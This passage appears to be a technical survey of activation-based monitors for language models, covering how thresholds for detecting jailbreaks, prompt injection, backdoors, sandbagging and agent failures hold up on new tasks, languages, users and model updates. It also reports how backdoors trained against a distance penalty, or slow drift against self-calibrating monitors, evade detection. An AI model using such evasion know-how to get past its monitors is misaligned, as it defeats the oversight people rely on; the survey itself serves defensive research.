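| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13 | 17 | 17 | 22 |
| Harmful, undisguised | 27 | 65 | 61 | 92 |
| Harmful, mild role-play | 62 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Harmful, gibberish added | 66 | 85 | 99 | 99 |
| Harmful, DAN | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On the three smaller models, much of the score seems to come from strange wording. All four attack rows contain the same kind of harmful content, but Llama-3-8B's monitor flagged only 27% of the plainly worded requests, about twice its false-positive rate. The information needed to detect these requests was available, since a detector trained on labeled examples separated them from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.647 for the distance score. The two methods performed more similarly on Qwen2.5-14B, with AUROCs of 0.981 and 0.937, although that model also had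 the most false positives.

An experiment on prompt injection also suggests that the score responds to unfamiliar inputs. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model has been asked to read, such as an email. Min and colleagues calibrated their monitor on clean examples from the same setting, and it flagged every injected instruction written in ordinary language. When the attacker inserted malicious code instead, the monitor caught all of it in emails. In programming questions, where code is common, it caught 100% on Qwen2.5-14B but only 91% on Gemma-2-9B, 88% on Qwen2.5-7B and 43% on Llama-3-8B. A harmless email that quotes a few lines of code might well set off the monitor calibrated on emails.

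Length, at least, doesn't explain these results. In every combination of model and setting, the score tended to rise less for the examples that the injection lengthened most.

An attacker who controls the model's training can also train it to evade the score. Min and colleagues trained backdoors into Llama-3-8B with an added penalty for a high distance. A light penalty made no difference. With the heaviest penalty, 76.5% of triggered prompts went undetected for one type of backdoor, but only 16.5% and 4% for two others.

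In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) measured distance between trajectories of predictions rather than trajectories of activations. They trained lenses, small maps that convert the activation at each layer into a provisional prediction of the next word. For a multiple-choice question, the lenses show how the probability of each answer changes from layer to layer. The researchers fitted a local outlier factor to half of the clean questions in a task, then tested it on the other half, with and without an injected instruction to print a wrong answer.

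On five classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, the average AUROC was 0.997 for GPT-2 and for Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The AUROC was much lower on knowledge questions. For the largest model, it was 0.80 on one set of school science questions and 0.67 on another. The attacks still worked on that model, switching its answer to the planted one every time in the median task. The AUROC probably differs because a classification task has the same few answers throughout, so its normal trajectories resemble each other, while each science question has its own answers.

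The near-perfect figure is also less informative than it looks. The injected sentence was the same each time apart from the planted answer, so a text filter could have found it. Each detector also learned what was normal from the task it was tested on, so the figure doesn't show how many false alarms it would raise on a new task.

### Agent runs compared with successful runs

An agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps by calling software tools, can also fail without any attacker or unusual prompt. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied silent failures, in which an agent leaves the task unfinished but reports no error and ends with a polite message. Their agent, Llama-3.1-8B, served simulated airline and retail customers. They judged each run by the final state of the database, and only 64 of 660 runs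 succeeded.

Those 64 runs supplied the baseline. Naagarajan and Streif recorded the final-layer activation just before each of the agent's actions and computed the mean and standard deviation of every coordinate. A run's score is the diagonal distance of its most unusual step. When scoring a successful run, they left it out of the baseline. They compared the scores with several methods that don't use activations. One embeds the agent's text with a separate small language model and measures its distance from the text of successful runs. In another, a larger language model judges whether the run failed.

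| AUROC for failed runs | Both | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of transcript | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Distance between texts | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Language model as judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |
| Distance between activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |

The column for both domains is hard to interpret because retail runs failed more often (442 of 460) than airline runs (154 of 200). Labelling every retail run a failure and every airline run a success would give an AUROC of about 0.73 without using any information about what the agent did. The separate columns are fairer because they avoid this problem. On airline tasks, the activations scored only 0.014 higher than a simple step count. On retail tasks they scored far higher, but that comparison includes only 18 successful runs.

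Some of the remaining advantage may also come from familiar tasks. The agent attempted each task four times, so when one successful run is left out of the baseline, any other successes on that task stay in. A task the agent never completed has no runs in the baseline. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task would show how much this matters.

Failures with no visible sign were the hardest to detect. When Naagarajan and Streif excluded every run with a tool error, the activation score fell to 0.624 (95% confidence interval 0.523 to 0.720). Text distance scored 0.582, which is not clearly better than chance.

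Text distance was also more sensitive than the activations to a change outside the agent. When a different language model played the customer, the AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547 for text distance and rose from 0.781 to 0.810 for the activations. Both comparisons rest on few successes (21 and 13), but a drop as large as the one for text distance is hard to attribute to chance alone.

In seven further tests on arithmetic and financial questions, the activations outperformed text distance six times. They outperformed transcript length only four times and did worse than it twice. Their clearest advantage was in the largest test, 1,319 math problems given to Qwen2.5-7B, where the activations had an AUROC of 0.73 and text distance and transcript length each had 0.58.

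The baseline was fairly robust. Adding failed runs until they made up 30% of the reference set hardly changed the AUROC, probably because most steps of a failed run are normal. Changing how randomly the agent chose its words lowered the AUROC from 0.818 to 0.793, and building a new baseline raised it back to 0.814.

It is less clear whether a baseline built on airline tasks also works for retail tasks. Naagarajan and Streif report that it ranked runs in the other domain nearly as well as in its own, but they also warn that it does not transfer cleanly and say each deployment needs its own calibration. Both can be true if the scores keep their order in the new domain but shift in level, which would make the old threshold wrong.

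They recommend using the score to decide which runs a person should review first. At a threshold that flags 10% of successful runs, a combined score using activations, text and tool errors caught 63% of failures. Only a quarter of the flagged runs would be failures if 5% of all runs fail, and only 6% if 1% fail.

### A second model as the baseline

A stored mean gives no indication of what a harmless but unfamiliar prompt should look like inside the model. A second language model can give one, because it can process any prompt. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use this idea to audit a suspect model that may have a hidden behavior. They start from a public model they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat. In symbols, they choose the weights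 θ of the second model to minimize

(1/N) Σₓ Σₗ ‖rₗ(x; θ) − sₗ(x)‖²

where *sₗ(x)* is the suspect's activation at layer *l* for the last token of prompt *x*, *rₗ(x; θ)* is the second model's, and *N* is the number of prompts. The training needs no labels. Afterwards, the score of a new prompt is the remaining disagreement between the two models:

score(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(rₗ(x), sₗ(x))]

The cosine is 1 when two activations point in the same direction, so perfect agreement gives a score of zero.

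A question about tax forms may produce activations far from any stored mean, but if both models handle it the same way, their activations change together and the score stays low. The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't include the secret trigger, so the second model never learns the hidden behavior, and the two models diverge when the trigger appears.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested twelve suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They scored the same 518 groups of ten prompts on each model, and wrote most of the groups to cover the range of ordinary requests. They had planted a backdoor in one suspect that makes it produce a Voldemort quotation when a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter. Most groups got similar, low scores on this model, which is encouraging because they covered many topics. Prompts containing the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above the benign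 average. Across the eight suspects with backdoors, this figure ranged from 7 to 205.

The method also worked on a model trained to underperform on multiple-choice tests (26 standard deviations) and on one trained to cheat on coding tasks (22). It was weaker on possible political censorship in two Chinese models, with scores of 5.0 for Qwen2.5 and 0.85 for DeepSeek. The DeepSeek score is below the 1.645 cutoff that Haselhorst and colleagues use for an unusual score, which 5% of a normal distribution would exceed.

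Prompts that resemble a trigger but should not activate the behavior also score high. Haselhorst and colleagues collected such prompts, and the average score was above the cutoff for six of the eight backdoored models. For one model, it was 33 standard deviations above normal. These scores can help an auditor find the trigger. If several harmless prompts about Harry Potter score high, for example, the trigger may be related to Harry Potter. In a monitor on live traffic, the same high scores would be false alarms.

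Some disagreement may also be unrelated to hidden behavior. For the censorship suspects and two of the backdoored models, the clean model was related to the suspect, but the suspect was not derived from it. Two models trained separately to refuse harmful requests will do so somewhat differently, so sensitive prompts can score high even if nobody has tampered with either model.

Hiding a backdoor from this method seems to make it fire less reliably, though Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on only one backdoor. They retrained the Harry Potter model with a penalty for departing from the clean model's activations. Before retraining, the group of prompts about Harry Potter ranked first of 518. A milder penalty moved it to 31st, and the backdoor fired on 48% of its triggers. The strongest penalty moved it to 86th, but the backdoor then fired on only 13%.

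The second model will also learn any misbehavior that appears on ordinary prompts, so the two models will agree and the score will stay low. A stored mean has the same weakness, but matching takes considerably more compute because each audit requires fine-tuning a full model.

### Holding out whole tasks

An engineer can measure how a monitor treats harmless new tasks before any arrive, by pretending that a known task is new. The important step is to divide the harmless prompts by task. A random split puts some prompts from every task on both sides, so nothing in the test is unfamiliar and the false-positive rate comes out close to its target. The procedure applies to any distance score:

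1. Sort the harmless prompts into tasks, such as translation, programming, fiction and customer email. Set one task aside and compute the baseline and the threshold from the others.
2. Run the task that was set aside and record what share of it the monitor flags. Repeat with each task in turn.
3. Report these false-positive rates one by one, next to the rate for fresh prompts from familiar tasks. An average would hide a task on which the monitor flags nearly everything.
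4. Add misbehavior to the task that was set aside and compare it with harmless prompts from that same task. Include near misses, such as a trigger word in a context where the model behaves normally.
5. Put simple text-based detectors through the same steps, each with its own threshold set to the same false-positive rate on the familiar tasks.

Step 4 can change the conclusion. Suppose scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for familiar harmless prompts, 1.8 for harmless translation requests and 2.6 for attacks hidden in translation requests. The score separates the attacks from familiar prompts with an AUROC of 0.97, but from harmless translation requests with an AUROC of only 0.71. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of familiar prompts and about 61% of the attacks, but also about 30% of the harmless translation requests.

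Even a small amount of new traffic would then cause most of the false alarms. If 5% of a million daily prompts were harmless translation requests and the rest were familiar, the translation requests would produce about 15,000 false alarms a day and the familiar prompts about 9,500.

For step 5, reasonable choices are the length of the text, a keyword search, the distance between text embeddings and, in agent runs, the number of steps. If one of these does as well as the activations, it is usually the better monitor. It takes little compute, and if it reads only the user's prompt, it can keep its baseline when the developer updates the model. A detector that measures an agent's text or counts its steps needs a new baseline after an update, because the new model may write more or take more steps. In the airline tests by Naagarajan and Streif, failed runs averaged 5.5 steps with the 8-billion-parameter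 Llama model and 8.6 with a 70-billion-parameter one.

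## Differences between tasks, prompt formats and users

A threshold that flags the intended share of harmless prompts from one source can flag several times that share from another, even when the model stays the same. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured this with four open chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They set each threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a public collection of written instructions. With these thresholds, a linear probe flagged 12% to 20% of harmless prompts from ToxicChat and 15% to 26% of those from WildChat, two collections of prompts that real users had sent to chatbots.

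The small calibration sample does not explain the excess, because with 200 prompts chance could push the true rate to only about 9%, and all of the probe's rates were higher. The probe's training data may be part of the cause. Its 800 harmless examples included 300 from Dolly, and the probe gave other Dolly prompts lower scores than real users' prompts. Prompts from a probe's training sources are therefore a poor sample for setting its threshold.

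Setting the threshold on ToxicChat instead brought the false-positive rate back down to roughly 3–5%. It also showed how much of the probe's apparent success had come from too low a threshold. The table gives percentages for the linear probe, with detection averaged over twelve jailbreak families.

| Model | ToxicChat prompts flagged, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold (5%) | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold (1%) |
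|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19.8 | 95.4 | 70.5 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4 | 88.0 | 68.3 | 41.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 16.6 | 76.5 | 50.6 | 28.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.4 | 76.5 | 40.3 | 18.8 |

A small change in the threshold can greatly change how many attacks from a single family a detector catches. On Llama-2, another detector in the study caught 11.4% of one family at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of it at 7.6%. The prompts in that family share a template, so their scores are close together and cross the threshold at nearly the same point.

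Agents show a similar gap between calibration and use. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, monitored an agent that runs on Qwen2.5-7B and reads tool results containing hostile instructions. Two monitors with thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate had rates of 18.7% and 20.0% in the test. A third ranked the agent's attempts well, with an AUROC of 0.92, but at its 5% threshold it detected none of the 38 cases that included an unsafe attempt. (Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and labels the evidence insufficient.)

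New request formats can cause the same problem. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tests a guardrail that scores an agent's replies by text similarity. At its calibrated threshold, the guardrail flagged none of 192 harmless replies. When the request templates and source formats changed, it flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from another. This guardrail does not read activations, so the problem is not limited to monitors that do.

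### Exam questions after chat

New inputs can also make a monitor flag less often. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) tested a simple activation monitor on five backdoored models, for comparison with their own method. The monitor runs each prompt through the fine-tuned model and the base model it came from. Its score is the length of the difference between the two models' activations at the middle layer, just before the first word of the answer. They set the threshold at the 98th percentile of scores on 5,000 WildChat prompts, so that the monitor would flag about 2% of ordinary chat.

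The monitor flagged no exam questions from the MMLU benchmark in four of the models and 1.24% of them in the fifth. It flagged between 39% and 85% of harmful requests without the backdoor's trigger, which are false alarms for a backdoor detector because the backdoor is inactive. In three of the models, it flagged fewer harmful requests with the trigger than without it.

Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the false alarms on harmful requests to the score being a single length. Fine-tuning had taught these models both to refuse harmful requests and to obey the trigger, and either behavior can make the two activations differ. Exam questions probably involve neither. An engineer who tested this monitor only on a standard benchmark would conclude that it almost never raises a false alarm, and would discover otherwise when users began asking about weapons or drugs. The lack of alarms on exam questions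 also means that the threshold sits well above their normal scores, so a real anomaly among them has to be larger to raise an alarm.

### Prompts of a million tokens

The most extreme failure in these studies comes from prompt length. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts padded with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

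The standard linear probe averages its score over all tokens, which dilutes a short request in a long prompt. Suppose a harmful request takes up 50 tokens that score 10 each, and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 4.5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.9994, almost the same as the −1 of a prompt with no harmful request. A separate threshold for long prompts would hardly help, because harmless prompts are likely to differ from each other by much more than 0.0006.

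An attention probe replaces the plain average with a learned weighted average. This is still not enough at this length, because even if each of the 50 harmful tokens gets 100 times the weight of an ordinary one, together they make up only 0.55% of the total weight.

Taking the highest token score instead of an average removes the dilution. Kramár and colleagues' version, MultiMax, finds the highest-scoring token for each of several learned directions and adds up those scores. But longer harmless prompts have more chances to produce a high score. If one harmless token in a million exceeds the threshold, independently of the others, 0.1% of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens will raise an alarm, compared with 59% of those with 900,000 tokens.

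Two designs compromise between averages and maximums. One takes the peak of an exponential moving average in which each new token counts for half. The other computes an attention-weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest, so a single odd token usually counts for less. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions, to try about 2,500 designs.

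They chose each probe's threshold on short prompts, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The results below therefore show how these thresholds perform on other kinds of prompts. All figures are percentages, and the last row is for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

| Method | Flagged: harmless short | Flagged: harmless long | Flagged: harmless multi-turn | Missed: short attacks | Missed: long attacks | Missed: multi-turn attacks | Missed: rewritten attacks |
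|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of tokens | 1.05 | 0.5 | 8.20 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 63.32 | 47.56 |
| Peak of moving average | 1.01 | 13.55 | 75.41 | 11.37 | 1.73 | 5.41 | 14.15 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 3.28 | 9.98 | 87.88 | 35.91 | 43.39 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.17 | 4.92 | 9.40 | 1.34 | 29.34 | 35.50 |
| MultiMax | 0.3 | 7.76 | 3.28 | 15.31 | 0.4 | 30.50 | 44.78 |
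| Highest ten-token window | 0.7 | 1.23 | 11.48 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 26.25 | 42.46 |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.1 | 1.72 | 6.56 | 9.74 | 4.76 | 32.05 | 27.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 19.67 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 13.51 | 20.65 |

Kramár and colleagues selected the probe with the ten-token window for further experiments. It reduced missed long attacks to 3% with few false alarms, though it was trained only on short prompts. An attention probe trained on long prompts did slightly better on them, but training it took 22 times the resources because the activations do not fit in the accelerators' memory. Relying on maximums can cause many false alarms. MultiMax missed almost no long attacks but flagged nearly 8% of long harmless prompts, and a larger variant flagged 82%.

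Other changes of input remained unsolved. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that unfold over several turns and 42% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. Its false-positive rate also varied widely under a single threshold. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests, 6.7% of harmless questions about security and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. (The last figure is imprecise. All the percentages in that column are multiples of 1/61, so the test set probably had 61 conversations, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 22%.)

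Adding a second check partly makes up for this. When the probe classified the clear cases and only the uncertain ones went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination could make fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. However, the error bars are wide, and the study covers only one kind of misuse and excludes the model's own outputs.

### Ranking and thresholds after rewording or translation

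High AUROC on unfamiliar data is common. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic text to recognize situations where serious harm is possible. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91 on varied, unseen real-world data. That is good evidence that the ranking carries over, but AUROC doesn't measure how many alarms a fixed threshold would raise. Gao also tested a monitor for high-stakes inputs that combines activations with features of the text. Its AUROC was 0.957, but it caught only 64% of the high-stakes inputs with a threshold set for 5% false alarms.

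Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, tried to separate the two kinds of loss. They inserted three learned vectors near the system prompt of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much the final token attended to them. A classifier made of decision trees turned these attention measurements, rather than hidden states, into a harmfulness score. The researchers set the score's alarm threshold using ordinary English prompts, then changed the prompts. The table compares that threshold with one they reset using labeled examples of the changed prompts. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful prompts caught, and 1 is perfect.

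| Test prompts | AUROC | F1, old threshold | F1, re-set threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 0.985 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| English round-trip translation | 0.987 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| Chinese | 0.802 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| French | 0.778 | 0.688 | 0.749 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.559 | 0.664 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that thresholds fail before rankings, since F1 fell by more than AUROC in the last four rows. That comparison is shaky because the two measures have different scales. Choosing a new threshold recovered less than a third of the lost F1 on WildJailbreak (a set of jailbreak prompts) and in French, and none in Chinese. The rest of the loss must have come from worse ranking or a different share of harmful prompts, which also affects F1. When the researchers weighted harmful and harmless prompts equally, a threshold from the original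 data scored 0.790 on WildJailbreak, and the best possible threshold scored 0.796.

In another test, closer to how a deployed monitor works, they set the threshold at a fixed quantile of the scores on harmless prompts alone. This threshold kept its false-positive rate on the original kind of data and did nearly as well as possible on paraphrases. On WildJailbreak it caught 3% of harmful prompts, while a correctly placed threshold would have caught 25%. Harmless prompts there presumably scored lower than those in the calibration set, so the threshold was too high. Tehabsim and colleagues found the opposite error, a threshold too low for real traffic, so an engineer can't correct for new inputs by always moving the threshold in the same direction.

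Performance on the original prompts also poorly predicted which classifier would do best on the changed prompts. Two linear classifiers matched the decision trees on the original prompts, with AUROCs near 0.98, but on the changed prompts they averaged 0.55 and 0.64, while the trees averaged 0.75.

Two of the tests show that a change of format can mislead the tester. Translating the prompts into Japanese reduced AUROC to 0.228, far below chance, but it also made the prompts more similar in style, so Luo and colleagues do not treat this as clear evidence about the effect of Japanese. When they encoded only the harmful prompts as strings of letters and digits, AUROC was 0.85 to 0.89. It dropped to about 0.5 when they encoded the harmless prompts as well, which shows that the higher score came from the encoding.

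### What differs between users

Among user characteristics, language has the clearest evidence. Oppong and colleagues' results cover African languages, and an undated model card, *LLM Guardrails Probing*, adds some for Russian. A probe on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 base model ranked prompts nearly as well in Russian as in English, with an area under the precision–recall curve (another measure of ranking) of 0.886 compared with 0.932. But its F1 averaged over safe and unsafe prompts fell from 0.806 in English to 0.460 in Russian, not far above the roughly 0.33 that labeling every prompt the same way would score on a balanced set. This suggests that the threshold was misplaced. For the version of Gemma 3 tuned to follow instructions, F1 fell much less, from 0.794 to 0.702.

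The languages that produce extreme readings also vary by model. Zhong and Raghunathan ran the same million conversations through three models and collected those that gave the highest or lowest value on each of many internal directions. English made up 62.5% of the extremes for Llama 3.1 8B but 43.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B. If a company switches models, its false alarms could shift from one group of users to another.

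The evidence on dialect, personas and system prompts concerns activations rather than alarms. *It's How You Ask* found sensitivity to wording, which suggests that dialect could also shift scores, and Usama and Chang found large effects from persona prompts. Neither study measured false-positive rates, so the results justify testing for unequal alarm rates but are not enough to predict how large the differences would be.

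Longer conversations are more likely to contain a false alarm because each message is another chance for one. If every message in a harmless conversation has an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm, 40% of ten-message conversations will contain at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Without independence, as Gao points out, the share could be anywhere between 5% and 50%. Keeping it at 5% in the independent case would require a rate of about 0.5% per message. In a robot experiment reported in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) set a threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from undisturbed runs. Warnings covered only 2.6% of the steps in those same runs, yet there were 3.32 separate warnings per run.

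These experiments all report results by dataset, task, language or model. None reports alarm rates for individual users, so they don't show how much those rates would differ between two people doing the same work in the same language.

### One threshold or several

A threshold set from a pooled baseline can meet its target false-alarm rate overall and still flag harmless prompts from some users much more often than from others. Suppose the target is 1%, and a service gets a million harmless prompts a day, 90% from a large group of users and 10% from a small one. If the threshold flags 0.5% of the large group's prompts and 5.5% of the small group's, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%. But the large group gets 4,500 false alarms a day and the small group gets 5,500, which makes a harmless prompt from the small group eleven times as likely to be flagged.

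The difference is larger for people who use the service often. With 20 independent prompts a day, someone in the large group has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm on a given day, and someone in the small group has a 68% chance. If alarms lead to refusals or account reviews, members of the small group will notice them.

If scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the small group's average needs to be only 0.98 higher to produce this. Separate thresholds would bring both groups to 1%, but the effect on detection depends on whether harmful prompts from the small group also score higher. The table assumes that harmful prompts from the large group score 3 on average, with the same standard deviation.

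| | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, large group | 0.5% | 1% |
| False alarms, small group | 5.5% | 1% |
| Harmful prompts caught, large group | 66% | 75% |
| Harmful prompts caught, small group, if they also score 0.98 higher | 92% | 75% |
| Harmful prompts caught, small group, if they do not | 66% | 38% |

In the first case, separate thresholds make both kinds of error equal across the groups, which is hard to object to. In the second, they protect harmless users in the small group but also let most of its misuse through. The engineer can't tell which case applies from harmless traffic alone. That requires labeled harmful prompts from the small group, which may be scarce for a rare language.

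Tasks and customers are the easiest groups to separate. A business customer usually has one system prompt, one template and a narrow range of requests, so its harmless activations vary less than those of all customers together. Min and colleagues had to calibrate separately for their email and code settings. A customer that sends thousands of prompts a day provides enough data for its own threshold within a week. Its users cannot easily switch to another customer's threshold, whereas anyone could switch between thresholds set by language or content type by changing languages or pasting in a code repository.

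Dividing traffic by every relevant feature soon uses up the data. Six languages, five ranges of length and eight tasks make 240 combinations, many of them almost empty. A baseline conditioned on these features avoids the problem by predicting the normal score instead of storing one for every combination:

z = (s − m(x)) / σ(x)

Here *s* is the monitor's score, and *m(x)* and *σ(x)* are the average and spread to expect from harmless prompts with the same observable features. If the effects of language, length and task add up, *m* needs only 17 coefficients, and one threshold on *z* works for all users. The assumption can fail, for instance if length matters for code but not for fiction, so an engineer should still measure the false-positive rate in the larger combinations of language, length and task. The features should be ones that the service observes anyway, such as length and language,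 because guessing users' gender or origin to adjust their thresholds would create a new problem.

Adding examples from a neglected group to the pooled reference set has less predictable effects. Tehabsim and colleagues made the equivalent change to the harmful examples in a detector that compares each prompt with stored harmless and harmful ones. They replaced 200 of the 800 harmful examples with prompts resembling one family of attacks. On Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of the targeted family fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and average detection of the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

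### Baselines for individual users

A baseline for each user would be the most extreme form of separate thresholds. Some users are unusual, such as a security researcher who asks about malware every day, and a personal baseline could spare them constant false alarms.

Few users send enough prompts to support one. Gao gives the smallest number of independent harmless examples, *m*, that can certify any threshold:

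m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

Here *α* is the highest false-positive rate allowed, and *δ* is the accepted risk of exceeding it. With *δ* at 5%, an *α* of 5% requires 59 examples and an *α* of 1% requires 299. With only that many examples, the threshold has to be the highest score in the sample, which may be too high to catch much. One of Gao's experiments had only 23 independent examples, too few for even an *α* of 10%, so the procedure set no threshold.

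The examples also have to be independent, and prompts from the same afternoon's work are not. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) addresses a similar problem in factory images, where pictures of the same specimen resemble each other, and recommends calibrating on independent units instead of single images. For a chat service, the unit might be a conversation. A user who starts three conversations a week would need almost two years to reach 299.

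A compromise is to blend each user's own threshold with the pooled one, giving the user's more weight as data accumulates. If that weight is n/(n + 1,000), where n is the user's number of prompts, a user with 200 prompts would get a threshold one-sixth of the way from the pooled value to their own. This keeps thresholds more stable but changes very little for most users.

Another objection to personal baselines is privacy, because they depend on the link between a prompt and the person who wrote it, which a pooled reference set can drop. Storing the activations themselves would be the worst choice, since probes can recover traits and styles of wording from them. At the size calculated earlier for Llama-3-8B, activations for 200 prompts from each of a million users would also take up about 52 terabytes. A running count, mean and standard deviation of each user's scores would provide most of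 what a baseline needs in three numbers per user, though even these could show that someone often asks about sensitive subjects.

The most serious problem is that a personal baseline can include a misuser's habits as normal. Harmful prompts are too rare to affect a pooled sample much, but they are concentrated in a few accounts. If a tenth of one person's prompts are harmful, a history of 200 contains about 20 of them. A threshold that flags 1% of that person's prompts can then catch at most a tenth of the harmful ones, even if those score highest. Shire and Kim found that when harmful prompts with very high scores made up only 1% of a stored reference set of 1,000, a threshold reset using that set flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

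Zhong and Raghunathan encountered a milder form of this problem by accident. Their main method records the normal range of activations along many directions and flags prompts whose activations fall outside it. It flagged every triggered answer in four of five models that shared a fine-tuning method, but only 67% in the fifth. They attribute the difference to two of that model's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations they used for calibration. The method also widens the range each time it flags something, so it may catch a trigger the first time and miss it afterwards.

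Baselines that keep updating themselves carry the same risk over time. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that monitors adjusting their thresholds to hold the alarm rate steady also adjust to any slow change. Someone who moved gradually from harmless chemistry questions to dangerous ones could pass unnoticed while the alarm rate stayed on target. In robot experiments in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a monitor that updated its threshold only after successful runs flagged 94.1% of failing runs, with a false-alarm rate of 8.2%. When it updated after every run, including failures, it flagged 29.4%.

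A chat service has no equally clear record of success, so it can't easily restrict the updates to harmless prompts. It could instead let a personal baseline lower a user's threshold but never raise it above the pooled one. A sudden change in how a stolen account was used would then trigger an alarm sooner, and a misuser would gain nothing by building up a history. But the security researcher would get no fewer false alarms, and false alarms would increase overall. In the example with two groups, applying this rule to each group would raise the overall false-positive rate from 1% to 1.45% and leave the small group's rate at 5.5%.

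## What model updates do to a trained probe

Even if users keep sending the same kinds of prompts, a model update can change how well a frozen probe ranks them, how many alarms it raises, or both. Shire and Kim studied alarm rates, but most experiments on model updates have measured the ranking.

### Translation, rotation and loss of signal

A two-dimensional example shows how an update can change the ranking. Suppose an activation has only two coordinates. In the original model, activations from harmless prompts form a cloud centered on (0, 0) and those from harmful prompts form another centered on (3, 0), both with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best linear probe uses only the first coordinate. Its AUROC is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and *d* is the distance between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations. Here *d* is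 3, so the AUROC is 0.983.

A translation adds the same vector to every activation. If an update moves both clouds by (−1, 2), every score falls by 1, which affects the alarms but not the AUROC.

A rotation changes the direction in which the two groups differ. If the harmful cloud rotates 60° around the harmless one, its center moves to (1.5, 2.6). The frozen probe still uses only the first coordinate, where the separation has halved, so its AUROC falls to 0.856. The distance between the clouds hasn't changed, and a new probe trained on the updated model would return to 0.983.

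Loss of signal means the clouds move closer together. If the harmful center moves to (1.5, 0), the frozen probe again has an AUROC of 0.856, but a new probe can do no better.

| Update | AUROC, frozen probe | AUROC, new probe | Angle between old and new class directions | Average harmless score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0° | 0 |
| Translation by (−1, 2) | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0° | −1 |
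| Rotation by 60° | 0.856 | 0.983 | 60° | 0 |
| Half the separation lost | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0° | 0 |

A fall in AUROC rules out a pure translation, but an engineer needs to train a new probe to tell a rotation from a loss of signal. To detect a translation, the engineer has to compare the probe's scores on the same harmless prompts before and after the update. The angle is the least useful of these measurements on its own. It shows that the class direction moved, but not how much the probe's performance fell, because real activations don't spread equally in all directions and movement into a direction that the probe ignores doesn't lower AUROC.

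Real updates mix all three kinds of change. A new probe that fails is also weaker evidence than one that succeeds, because the information may still be present in a form that a linear probe can't use, or the training set may be too small for the probe to learn to detect it.

### 2,520 frozen probes

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and then tested them unchanged on updated versions. The probes covered four monitoring tasks:

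- Harmfulness: prompts that the WildGuardMix dataset labels as harmful or harmless.
- Privacy: text with or without concrete personal information.
- Refusal: prompts from XSTest, which pairs unsafe requests with safe ones that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.
- High stakes: synthetic prompts that cover the same topics with high or low stakes.

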